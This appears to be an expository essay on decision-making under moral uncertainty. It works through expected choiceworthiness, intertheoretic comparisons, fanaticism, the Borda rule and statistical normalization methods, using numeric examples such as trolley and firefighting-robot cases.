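# Comparing stakes across moral theories: can a machine maximize expected choiceworthiness?

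## Why expected choiceworthiness needs a common unit

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the facts. For example, someone may know exactly how many children a gift of bed nets would protect from malaria and still not know how strong the duty to help distant strangers is. One natural way to act under moral uncertainty is to treat it like ordinary risk. Just as an investor weighs each possible outcome by its probability, an agent unsure which moral theory is true could weigh each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is true.

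MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule of this kind. A moral theory, for their purposes, is a complete ranking or scoring of the options in every decision. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, is one family of such theories. Deontology, which holds some acts wrong in themselves even when they bring better results, is another. The agent's credence in a theory is its degree of belief that the theory is true, from 0 to 1, and the credences sum to 1. Choiceworthiness is the net strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to one theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

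EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, means choosing the option with the highest sum.

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can push a bystander into its path, which would kill the bystander and stop the trolley, pull a switch to send it down a side track where two people stand, or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, the options score -1, -2 and -5, in that order, based on the number of deaths. Under a deontology in which only what the agent does counts and pushing is by far the worst act, they score -4, -1 and 0. The agent has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology.

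| Option | Utilitarianism (0.6) | Deontology (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | With deontology × 10 | With deontology ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | -1 | -4 | -2.2 | -16.6 | **-0.76** |
| Switch | -2 | -1 | **-1.6** | -5.2 | -1.24 |
| Do nothing | -5 | 0 | -3.0 | **-3.0** | -3.0 |

With the current scores, MEC recommends flipping the switch. Multiplying every deontological score by 10 changes the recommendation to doing nothing, and dividing them all by 10 changes it to pushing, even though neither rescaling alters either theory's judgments about the options.

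### What a theory's numbers mean

The last claim depends on what the scores represent. Both theories here are cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of differences between options are meaningful. On the deontology above, the step from pushing to switching is three times the step from switching to doing nothing. Gambles are the usual way to make sense of such ratios. On this theory, switching for certain is exactly as choiceworthy as a one-in-four chance of pushing combined with a three-in-four chance of doing nothing, because -1 is a quarter of -4. If we multiply all the scores by 10, the two remain equally choiceworthy, since -10 is a quarter of -40. Every other comparison within the theory also stays the same. In general, if CW represents a cardinal theory, so does k × CW + c for any positive k and any c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

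Adding a constant c to every deontological score raises every option's sum by 0.4c, so it doesn't change MEC's ranking of the options. Multiplying those scores by a factor k can change the ranking. The agent should push when k is below 0.5, switch when k is between 0.5 and 4.5, and do nothing when k is above 4.5. Until someone fixes k, the credence-weighted sum has no meaning. An intertheoretic comparison fixes k because it specifies how large a difference on one theory is relative to a difference on another.

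Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens the sum without such a statement to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Carr calls this the easy problem because ordinal theories pose a harder one. An ordinal theory ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another, so any numbering that keeps the order represents it equally well. Suppose the deontology were ordinal and an exchange rate fixed pushing at -4 and doing nothing at 0. Switching could still have any value between them, and MEC would pick switching if that value were -1 but pushing if it were -3.9. No exchange rate could help, because an ordinal theory has no differences to compare. For such theories MacAskill and Ord use a voting method, the Borda rule. Carr doubts that any credible theory is purely ordinal, because it would have to rank giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999,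 and both above bombing a school, without implying that the second gap is larger.

### Sceptics and the search for real comparisons

Several writers have concluded that there is no exchange rate between cardinal theories either. Hudson (1989) and Gracely (1996) held that theories are never comparable, and John Broome that they almost never are. One argument, just given, is that if a theory is no more than its ordering of options and gambles, its unit is arbitrary. Brian Hedden (2016) added that even natural-looking units lead to absurd advice. Hedden's agent is unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism, which values the sum of happiness, or average utilitarianism, and can raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises by 6 billion units and the average falls by half a unit. If one unit of total happiness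 counts the same as one unit of average happiness, MEC favours the larger population unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view.

Jacob Ross, whose 2006 article named the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, replied that incomparability would leave practical reason nearly powerless under moral uncertainty. Without comparisons, an agent can still rule out a dominated option, one that does worse than some alternative on at least one theory and better on none. But in the trolley case, each of the three options beats each of the others on one of the theories, so the agent can rule out nothing. Some sceptics would instead follow the theory they find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues object that an agent with 2% credence in utilitarianism, and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that all condemn the utilitarian choice, would then have to make that choice.

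Ross suggested recovering the exchange rate, k, from judgments about what it would be rational to do. Anyone convinced that switching is right at credences of 0.6 and 0.4 is committed to a k between 0.5 and 4.5. But these judgments usually depend on a prior view of the stakes. People who think a doubtful agent should give to the poor usually think so because they already believe the stakes are higher if the duty is real. An agent that is using MEC to decide what to do has no such judgment to start from.

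A more direct approach looks for judgments that two theories share. In an early proposal, Andrew Sepielli took any three options on which two theories give the same ratio of differences, and treated the differences themselves as equal across the theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that this yields inconsistent exchange rates. They compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory that gives extra weight to the worse off by valuing a life at the square root of the years lived. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and a rescue would give each of them 9 more years. On both theories, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so the ratios match. The gain per person is 9 on utilitarianism and √25 - √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, an exchange rate of 9 to 1. If Annie and Betty are instead both 64, the ratios still match, but the prioritarian gain is √73 - √64, or about 0.54,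 and the rate is about 17 to 1 (MacAskill and colleagues round the gain to 0.5 and get 18). Sepielli withdrew the proposal.

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends a more limited kind of comparison on firmer grounds. In Tarsney's example, Clara is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure has value and 1 - p in one on which both do. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and call the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the second theory an aestheton. If Clara has no doubt about the value of pleasure, a hedon is worth the same on both theories, and the expected value of an option is its hedons plus (1 - p) times its aesthetons. At p = 0.6, an option that yields 30 aesthetons has an expected value of 12, which is higher than the 10 for an option that yields 10 hedons.

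This approach bases the comparison on the content of the theories, whereas Sepielli's relied on a coincidence in their arithmetic. Sometimes it gives only a range. Suppose one theory gives the interests of the badly off twice the weight of everyone else's, while utilitarianism weights all interests equally. It may be unclear whether the first theory gives the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does or gives everyone else less. Still, Tarsney argues, the weight it gives the badly off should lie between one and two times the utilitarian weight, and that is enough to settle many choices. MacAskill and colleagues object that the approach assumes what the sceptic denies, that a hedon has the same value across theories. That objection seems too harsh in Clara's case, because her theories agree about pleasure. It is stronger when theories differ more, and Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable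 theories may be few and small. The approach does not help the trolley agent, because its deontology gives the five deaths no weight, which leaves no shared value to hold fixed.

Whether two theories share a unit also depends on where they came from. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, contrasts two people deciding whether to eat fish. One is torn between the published views of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer, and has no reason to think that the two philosophers' numbers share a unit. The other is torn between her own intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she scores eating at 1 and abstaining at -1. Keeping the same unit in mind, she scores eating at -6 and abstaining at -1 if it is not. When she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, the expected choiceworthiness of eating is -2.5 and that of abstaining is -1, so she abstains. Her comparison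 is sound because she built both hypotheses on one scale. If a program takes its theories from different textbooks, there is likewise no reason to think that their numbers share a unit.

MacAskill and colleagues hold that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, which theories can assign in larger or smaller amounts. Two theories could then agree on every ratio while one puts more at stake throughout, and an agent unsure of the exchange rate could spread its credence over versions of different sizes. On this view it makes sense to ask what the exchange rate is, but averaging over possible rates gives different answers depending on which theory's unit is held fixed. Suppose the trolley agent thinks k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10. Whichever unit it holds fixed, the average multiplier on the other theory is 5.05, so MEC picks doing nothing if the utilitarian unit is fixed and pushing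 if the deontological unit is fixed. Only credences about how large each theory is on the absolute scale would decide between the two, and it is hard to see what evidence could bear on them.

*Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener 2019) does without the absolute scale. It treats comparisons as the result of ideal deliberation, under certain epistemic norms, about what one ought to do in light of one's uncertainty, so they do not hold independently of morally uncertain agents. This account needs fewer metaphysical assumptions. It also answers the complaint that Ross had the order of explanation backwards, by accepting that conclusions about what one ought to do under uncertainty explain the comparisons. But because the exchange rate comes out of the deliberation, an agent that wants to use the rate in MEC to make a decision must first deliberate some other way.

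### Fanaticism

Even with an exchange rate between theories, a theory with tiny credence can dominate decisions if its stakes are enormous, a problem known as fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. One per cent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so MEC forbids the lie. But Doug should also give a little credence to a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, and then the sums are undefined and MEC recommends nothing. Their main reply is that ordinary decision theory has the same trouble with, say, a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that a solution to one problem will probably solve the other. They admit that no wholly satisfactory solution exists.

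A theory with little credence can decide the choice even when its stakes are finite. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway with time to attend to only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are behind the closed door on the left. Under utilitarianism, which has credence 0.99, going left scores -1 and going right scores -2. Under deontology, which has credence 0.01, abandoning the visible victim is a grave breach, and going left scores -10,000 while going right scores -1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is -100.99 for going left and -11.98 for going right, so the robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that favors going left.

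The deontological scores are stipulated proxies for the force of an obligation. Dividing them by 100 changes the sums to -1.99 and -2.08, and the robot goes left. Whether the original verdict is fanatical or merely prudent therefore depends on whether the exchange rate between the theories was right.

The general result does not depend on these figures. Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if the final ranking matches the one the group would give alone and differs from the one the remaining theories would give. A rule is fanatical to degree k if, for any initial theories and actions, one can add theories with total credence of at most k that dominate. They prove that MEC is fanatical to every degree, however small, a property they call Pascalian. The proof adds a theory on which even the smallest gap between two actions is huge. In the trolley case, an added theory with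 credence 0.001 could determine the final ranking, whatever that theory's ranking was, if its gaps exceeded about 1,400 points.

Their remedy is to replace the average with a median. For each action, the robot orders the theories' scores and finds the one with no more than half the credence on either side. It then picks the action with the highest median. The medians are -1 for left and -2 for right, so it goes left. They prove that this rule is not fanatical to any degree below one half. The drawback is that a theory with more than half the credence determines every choice, however much is at stake under the others. The trolley agent would push at every exchange rate, because utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6. As a compromise, they suggest trimming only a moderate share of the extreme scores.

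Using the median also assumes what is in dispute, since Szabo and colleagues take all the theories to be on one numerical scale already, with a shared zero as well as a shared unit. The median needs that shared zero, although MEC does not. If three theories with equal credence score option A at 0, 5 and 1 and option B at 4, 0 and 2, the medians are 1 and 2, and B wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the first theory's scores changes nothing in what that theory implies, but the medians become 1 and 0, so A wins.

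## Voting instead of comparing: the Borda rule

A rule that uses only each theory's ranking of the options needs no shared unit or shared zero. William MacAskill proposed such a rule in a 2016 article in the journal *Mind*, and he and his colleagues restate the argument in their book. The argument draws an analogy with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective ranking. Each moral theory is treated as a voter, and the agent's credence in the theory as the number of votes that voter holds. When social choice theorists can compare the strength of different people's preferences, many of them favour adding up weighted utilities, which is the counterpart of MEC. When they know only how each person ranks the candidates, they study voting rules. MacAskill argues that an agent should likewise choose its method according to the information its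 theories provide. On this view, the sceptics who saw incomparability as a fatal problem had assumed that the same method must be used in every case.

The book's example of a theory that only ranks options is Kant's ethics. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which of the two differences is larger.

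### Choosing a voting rule

Two simple rules need only rankings. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the theory in which it has the most credence. Under My Favourite Option, it chooses the option most likely to be the best. MacAskill argues against both with the example of Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant is innocent. If she acquits, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would end in acquittal later, with much less risk of a riot.

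| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| Deontology | 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under both rules, Julia should convict, although she has 65% credence in theories on which convicting is the worst option. She is also certain that a retrial is at least second best. These facts don't affect the result because both rules use only the top-ranked option in each theory.

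Defenders of My Favourite Theory can better answer the earlier objection about 98 similar theories, which outweigh utilitarianism together but not singly. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that if those theories ought to count as a unit, then there is a principled way to individuate theories, which defenders of My Favourite Theory can use. This reply does not help in Julia's case, because her three theories really are different. Gustafsson still rejects My Favourite Theory because of how it performs over a sequence of choices, and argues that the Borda rule fails in the same way.

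Voting theorists often prefer rules based on head-to-head contests. Option A beats option B if the agent has more credence in theories that rank A above B than in theories that rank B above A. A Condorcet method always picks an option that beats every other, if there is one. For Julia, that option is the retrial, which beats convicting by 65 to 35 and acquitting by 69 to 31. Condorcet methods differ when no option beats all the rest, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

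MacAskill rejects all of these methods because of how they respond when credences change. In his example, Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb a munitions factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D). She then hears new arguments for the strictest of her five moral views.

| Moral view | Ranking, best first | Credence before | Credence after |
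|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Consequentialism that ignores enemy soldiers' deaths | D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Strict non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the change, D's worst defeat is by 4/16, which is smaller than any other option's, so Simpson–Kramer picks D. Afterwards, D loses to C by 8/20, while B's worst defeat is by only 2/20, so the method picks B. Jane has become more confident in the strict view, but the method's choice has moved from D to B, which that view ranks lower.

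MacAskill calls the condition that rules this out Updating Consistency. Under this condition, raising the credence in one theory, and lowering the others in proportion, should never make the overall ranking worse according to that theory. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method violates the equivalent condition for elections. In *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill gives Updating Consistency as the key reason for preferring the Borda rule.

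### How the Borda rule works

Under each theory, an option scores one point for every option it beats. The agent multiplies these points by its credence in the theory, adds them up across theories and chooses the option with the highest total. Julia's totals are 1.34 for a retrial, 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting. To deal with ties, the official definition also subtracts a point for every option ranked higher. When there are no ties, both versions rank the options in the same order.

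The Borda rule satisfies Updating Consistency because, when credence in a theory rises and the other credences shrink in proportion, each option's new total is a weighted average of its old total and its score on that theory. If one option was ahead of another on both, it stays ahead. In Jane's case, the rule picks A, the strict view's last choice, before the change and D, its second choice, afterward.

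Other rules that award points by rank also pass this test, including My Favourite Option, which gives a point for first place and nothing for the rest. Among such rules, only the Borda rule also satisfies a condition called Cancellation. This condition requires a rule to rank all the options equally if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one.

In the trolley case from the previous section, utilitarianism (0.6) ranks pushing first, switching second and doing nothing last, and deontology (0.4) reverses the order. Pushing scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, switching scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and doing nothing scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The Borda rule therefore selects pushing, whereas MEC selected switching with the original numbers.

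Switching could not win outright at any credences. It always scores exactly 1, while the better of the other two options scores more than 1 unless the credences are equal, in which case all three tie. MacAskill and colleagues accept this consequence of Cancellation. They say that favouring the middle option in an even split would be the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion, and MEC is neutral about risk. This is a fair reply if the theories are ordinal. But the trolley theories are cardinal. Switching is attractive because each theory puts it only one point below the best option and three points above the worst, but the Borda rule uses only the rankings and so treats it as exactly halfway down. For this reason MacAskill and colleagues reserve the rule for ordinal theories and use a different method when theories are cardinal but incomparable.

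### Splitting and removing options

The result can also depend on how finely the agent divides its options. Suppose it has credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks A above B and 0.4 in one that ranks B above A. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose the agent adds a third option, B′, which is a slightly worse way of doing B and which both theories rank just below B. A now scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, B scores 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4 and B′ scores 0.4, so B wins.

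MacAskill and colleagues fix the rule by adding a measure, which assigns each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. An option's score on a theory becomes the total measure of the options below it minus the total measure of those above it. When an option splits, its parts share its measure. MacAskill and colleagues test this change on Graham Oddie's trolley case. Under the original rule, flipping the switch scores highest until the agent learns that the switch can go either left or right, with the same result. Doing nothing then scores highest. With the measure, flipping the switch scores highest both times, and its score stays the same.

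The repair works there because the two ways of flipping the switch tie on every theory, but it fails for B and B′. Suppose A has a measure of one half, and B and B′ have a quarter each. A scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and B still wins with 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.15. A would win only if B′ had a measure below 0.2, and neither theory determines that measure. Dividing A into a better and a slightly worse version of equal measure would also restore A's lead. Since an agent can do almost anything a little less well, the choice of measure matters a good deal.

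Removing an option can change the result too. Jason, a manager, is choosing among three applicants and has credence 0.3 in the ranking A > B > C, 0.3 in B > C > A, and 0.4 in C > A > B. The Borda totals are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for C, so he should hire C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, so he should hire B. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that removing options the agent would not have chosen should not change its choice.

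Such an agent may be open to exploitation. If Jason were offered two applicants at a time, he would swap A for C, C for B, and B for a slightly worse version of A. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such arguments succeed, and cite Arif Ahmed's work on how agents with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by regulating their own choices. Gustafsson replies that a very minimal form of backward induction, in which the agent reasons from the last choice to the first, defeats Ahmed's proposal. In elections, rules that violate contraction consistency also give voters a reason to misreport their rankings, but moral theories cannot misreport theirs.

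The agent could avoid the problem by scoring each option against every conceivable option, not just the available ones. Removing A would then not change the scores of B and C. But the agent would have to know what share of all conceivable options ranks below each applicant, and MacAskill and colleagues see no way to find out. They tentatively keep the narrow version, which counts only the options in the current decision, and accept the inconsistency.

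### Does the rule invent cardinal values?

Tarsney's main objection in *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) is that the Borda rule treats ordinal theories as if they were cardinal. Tarsney points out that ranks are a sensible guide to strength of preference in elections, because a voter who places many candidates between two others probably has a stronger preference between those two. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, likewise describes the Borda approach as imputing intensity from rank, and sees severe reliability problems in doing so. A truly ordinal theory has no intensity for the rank to estimate, and Tarsney asks why third from last should earn exactly twice as many points as second from last.

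MacAskill and colleagues hold that Borda scores are a means of reaching a decision and do not represent choiceworthiness. They defend the Borda rule because it satisfies conditions such as Updating Consistency and Cancellation. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, concedes that these formal advantages make it hard to call the rule arbitrary. But the advantages do not explain why an irrelevant option such as B′ should count in B's favour. That would be reasonable if B′ were evidence of a large gap between B and A, but here it provides no such evidence.

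Tarsney's other objection, in a 2019 reply to MacAskill in *Mind*, is that no natural measure seems to keep irrelevant empirical details from affecting the result. In the same article, Tarsney proposes a Condorcet method, the uncovered set, that needs no measure. Option A covers option B if A beats B, anything that beats A also beats B, and anything that ties with A at least ties with B. The agent may choose any option that no other covers. In the splitting example, A beats both B and B′, so it remains the only choice.

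Tarsney holds that this method mostly escapes MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods, and Jane's case shows how. Before her credences change she may choose A, B or D, and afterwards A, C or D. As the strict view gains credence, its top-ranked option, C, replaces B, which it ranks third. But the method gives less guidance. Jason may hire any of his three applicants, because they beat each other in a circle and so none covers another. The method also lets any theory with more than half the credence determine the choice, because that theory's top-ranked option beats every other, so the trolley agent would push.

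### Combining different kinds of theory

A real agent will probably have some credence in ordinal theories, some in cardinal theories that share a unit, and some in cardinal theories that do not. The obvious procedure is to apply MEC within each group of comparable theories, then combine the results with the incomparable cardinal theories, and finally add the ordinal theories using the Borda rule.

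MacAskill and colleagues reject this because it violates Updating Consistency. In their example, T₁ is ordinal, while T₂ and T₃ are cardinal and share a unit.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
| T₂ | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T₃ | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Combining T₂ and T₃ gives averages of 8, 10 and 12, a slight preference for C. The last stage keeps only the order of these averages and gives it the combined credence of 5/9, so C wins. If the agent then loses all confidence in T₂, the credences become 4/7 in T₁ and 3/7 in T₃, and A wins even though the agent has abandoned a theory that ranks A first.

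They therefore tentatively propose a single step. The agent turns each ordinal ranking into Borda scores and rescales them to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as each incomparable cardinal theory. It rescales together any theories that share a unit, which preserves their relative sizes. It then adds up each option's scores, weighted by its credence in each theory. In the example, T₁'s scores become 20, 10 and 0. The totals are 13.3 for A, 10 for B and 6.7 for C, and A wins both before and after the agent gives up T₂.

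Tarsney objects that equalizing variances can give too much influence to a theory that is indifferent among bad options. Suppose there are a million options, and ten ordinal theories agree that only the same hundred are worth considering. Nine of the theories rank the other 999,900 in detail, and the tenth treats them as equally bad. Tarsney concludes that the tenth theory's top-ranked option will win even if the theory's credence is only 1%. His conclusion overstates the effect if scores count the options both below and above, as in the book's definition. A step in rank among the good options then counts about 58 times as much on the tenth theory as on each of the others. If the other nine have 11% credence each, the tenth has about five times the influence of any one of them, which is far more than its credence warrants, but they can still outvote it when they agree.

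Tarsney also showed that the single step can violate Updating Consistency when the agent is unsure of the facts. Suppose T₁ is cardinal, with scores of 20, 10 and 0, and the rows for T₂ and T₃ describe one theory under two hypotheses about the facts. If the agent averages over the hypotheses before rescaling, C wins. But if the agent then rules out the hypothesis that favours A, A wins. MacAskill and colleagues respond by treating each combination of a theory and a factual hypothesis separately. This means averaging over the facts even for a moral theory that rejects averaging, such as one on which agents should make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. They accept this drawback because they think how to handle uncertainty is a question about rationality, not morality. Tarsney tentatively prefers working in stages as the least bad option, partly because many theories are neither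 simply ordinal nor simply cardinal. A theory that only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, or one that allows infinite values, has no obvious set of scores to rescale.

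## Rescaling theories by their statistics

When two theories are cardinal but share no unit, the Borda rule discards the cardinal information in both. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study rules that keep it. A statistical normalization rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread by some measure, such as the gap between the best and worst options. The agent can then apply MEC to the rescaled scores.

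Suppose there are 20 people on the track in the trolley case instead of 5, so that doing nothing scores -20 under utilitarianism. Six methods then give the following values for one deontological unit.

| Method | What it equalizes across theories | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Utilitarian units per deontological unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst score | 19 | 4 | 4.75 |
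| Max-mean | Best score minus mean score | 6.67 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Mean-min | Mean score minus worst score | 12.33 | 2.33 | 5.3 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean (figures show its square root, the standard deviation) | 8.73 | 1.70 | 5.1 |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median score | 6.33 | 1.33 | 4.75 |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two options | 12.67 | 2.67 | 4.75 |

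The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories in 2000, and economists had long discussed the same rule for comparing people's utilities. Max-mean and mean-min come from critics of that rule, Andrew Sepielli and the economist Amartya Sen, who mentioned them only to show that equalizing the range was arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the other three.

With credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent should switch at any exchange rate between 0.5 and 27, so the choice of method makes no difference. With credence 0.2, it should switch if the rate is below 4.5 and do nothing if the rate is above 4.5. It should therefore switch under max-mean and do nothing under the other five methods.

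With 5 people on the track, all six methods give a rate of exactly 1, and the agent switches. The rate is 1 because the two theories have the same pattern of scores. Adding 1 to the utilitarian scores of -5, -2 and -1 gives the deontological scores of -4, -1 and 0, but for different options. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, gives a reason to accept the result in such cases. The agent can think of itself as having one set of values and being unsure which option leads to which result, which is ordinary uncertainty about facts. The argument depends on the assumption that theories with the same pattern of scores have the same stakes. Anyone who thinks one theory could be a magnified copy of another will reject that assumption.

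### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose among the methods by a principle of equal say, under which theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. In their example, if we assume that average and total utilitarianism agree about the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will determine nearly every real choice about population, because the real world has billions of people. If we assume instead that they agree about the stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will determine nearly every choice. Each assumption seems to favour one theory before the agent has considered the merits of either.

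An obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, the agent should represent it that way. The strength of this objection depends on the purpose of the normalization. The purpose might be to describe how the stakes on different theories really compare, to depart from the real comparison so that theories with enormous stakes don't dominate, or to provide a way to decide when no real comparison exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on real comparisons, but they think it is relevant to the other two aims. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues appeal to it only for theories that cannot be compared.

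The book gives good reasons for this restriction. Suppose one version of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. The three possible worlds are empty, contain 100 humans, or contain 100 humans and 800 animals. The natural scores are 0, 100 and 100 on the first version and 0, 100 and 500 on the second, so humans have the same value on both. Range normalization shrinks the second set to 0, 20 and 100, which makes a human worth five times as much on the version that ignores animals. Variance normalization does nearly the same, with a ratio of about 4.6. Someone who is sure about the value of humans and unsure only about animals has no reason to accept either result.

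Another of the book's examples is Meursault, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. He stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. The more natural description is that less is at stake for him after each loss. If normalization described the real stakes, each loss would instead make his remaining values more important, until the last one disappeared and nothing mattered.

Departing from known stakes is also hard to justify. An agent that knows the real exchange rate but uses another no longer gives each theory's reasons their actual weight. It may want to avoid fanaticism this way, but it then needs an argument for preferring equal influence to accurate stakes.

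### Testing the methods on cases

Max-mean and mean-min treat a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 0 and one at -10, and another scores nine at 0 and one at 10. The best score is 1 above the mean on the first theory and 9 above it on the second. Max-mean therefore makes a unit on the first theory worth nine units on the second, and mean-min does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason why rare disasters should count for more or less than rare triumphs, and they reject both methods.

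They argue against range normalization with the example of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that limits value to between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad as the whole distance between the two limits. If that distance amounts to 20 billion lives, Sophie should not lie to save fewer than about 200 million people. Even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%, the ban would outweigh 200 lives.

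The trouble is that range depends only on the extremes. The ban puts every option at one extreme or the other, while utilitarianism puts nearly all of them close together in the middle. Variance, median deviation and mean difference also depend on the options in between, so all three reduce the ban's stakes relative to utilitarianism's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not find that intuitions about such cases favour any one of the three.

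Some arithmetic suggests that variance is the least secure of them in Sophie's case. If half of all options involve lying, the gap between lying and not lying is two standard deviations under the ban on lying. At 1% credence in the ban, Sophie should lie to save a family of four only if the standard deviation under utilitarianism is below 198 lives. Because variance squares distances, rare extremes have a large effect on it. Options at the two limits would raise the standard deviation above 198 lives even if they were only 4 in 10¹⁶ of all options. To have the same effect on median deviation, they would have to make up about 2 in 100 million.

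### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. One starts from the fact that a theory can never affect a decision if it scores all options equally. They propose measuring a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores.

With two options, we can plot any theory as a point, with its score for one option as the horizontal coordinate and its score for the other as the vertical. The uniform theories form a diagonal line. Each further option adds a dimension. In the trolley case, the deontology is the point (-4, -1, 0). The nearest uniform point has the mean score, -1.67, in all three places and is √8.67, or 2.94, away. This distance is √3 times the theory's standard deviation of 1.70. With n options, the distance is √n times the standard deviation, so theories are equally far from uniformity exactly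 when their variances are equal.

This result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we add up the differences along each axis instead, the nearest uniform point has the median score, -1, in all three places. The distance is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and equalizing such distances gives median-deviation normalization. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest uniform point has -2 in all three places, halfway between the best and worst scores. The distance is 2, half the range, so the argument now supports range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that others might favour another measure as a matter of mathematical taste.

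The argument also assumes that each decision has finitely many options and that all of them count equally. More seriously, distance measures influence only indirectly. A theory can be far from uniform because it assigns very different values to options that are terrible according to every theory, and those differences will rarely affect what the agent does.

### The value of a little more credence

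In their other argument, they measure a theory's influence on decisions directly. In voting theory, a voter's power is the chance that their vote changes the result when all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. For moral theories, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens when the agent adds a tiny amount of credence, p, to a theory T.

Let S be the credence-weighted sum of the scores before the change. Afterwards the sum is (1 - p)S + pT. Suppose B was ahead of A on S, but A is better than B by d on T. The extra credence puts A ahead only if B's lead was less than pd/(1 - p), which is roughly pd when p is small. If the agent knows nothing about S, the chance of such a small lead is proportional to d. A theory with twice the gap between A and B is therefore twice as likely to change the decision. Making this chance equal for all theories leads to mean-difference normalization.

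Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it also matters how much a changed decision improves things according to the theory. For a utilitarian, preventing a pinprick is worth far less than preventing a million deaths. Each change from B to A is an improvement of d according to T, so the expected improvement is proportional to d². The average of d² over randomly drawn pairs of options is twice the variance, so theories have the same expected improvement when they have the same variance, which is what variance normalization gives them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the improvement to be measured in the same unit that the agent uses to make the decision, and they prove that variance normalization is then the only method that gives every theory the same expected improvement.

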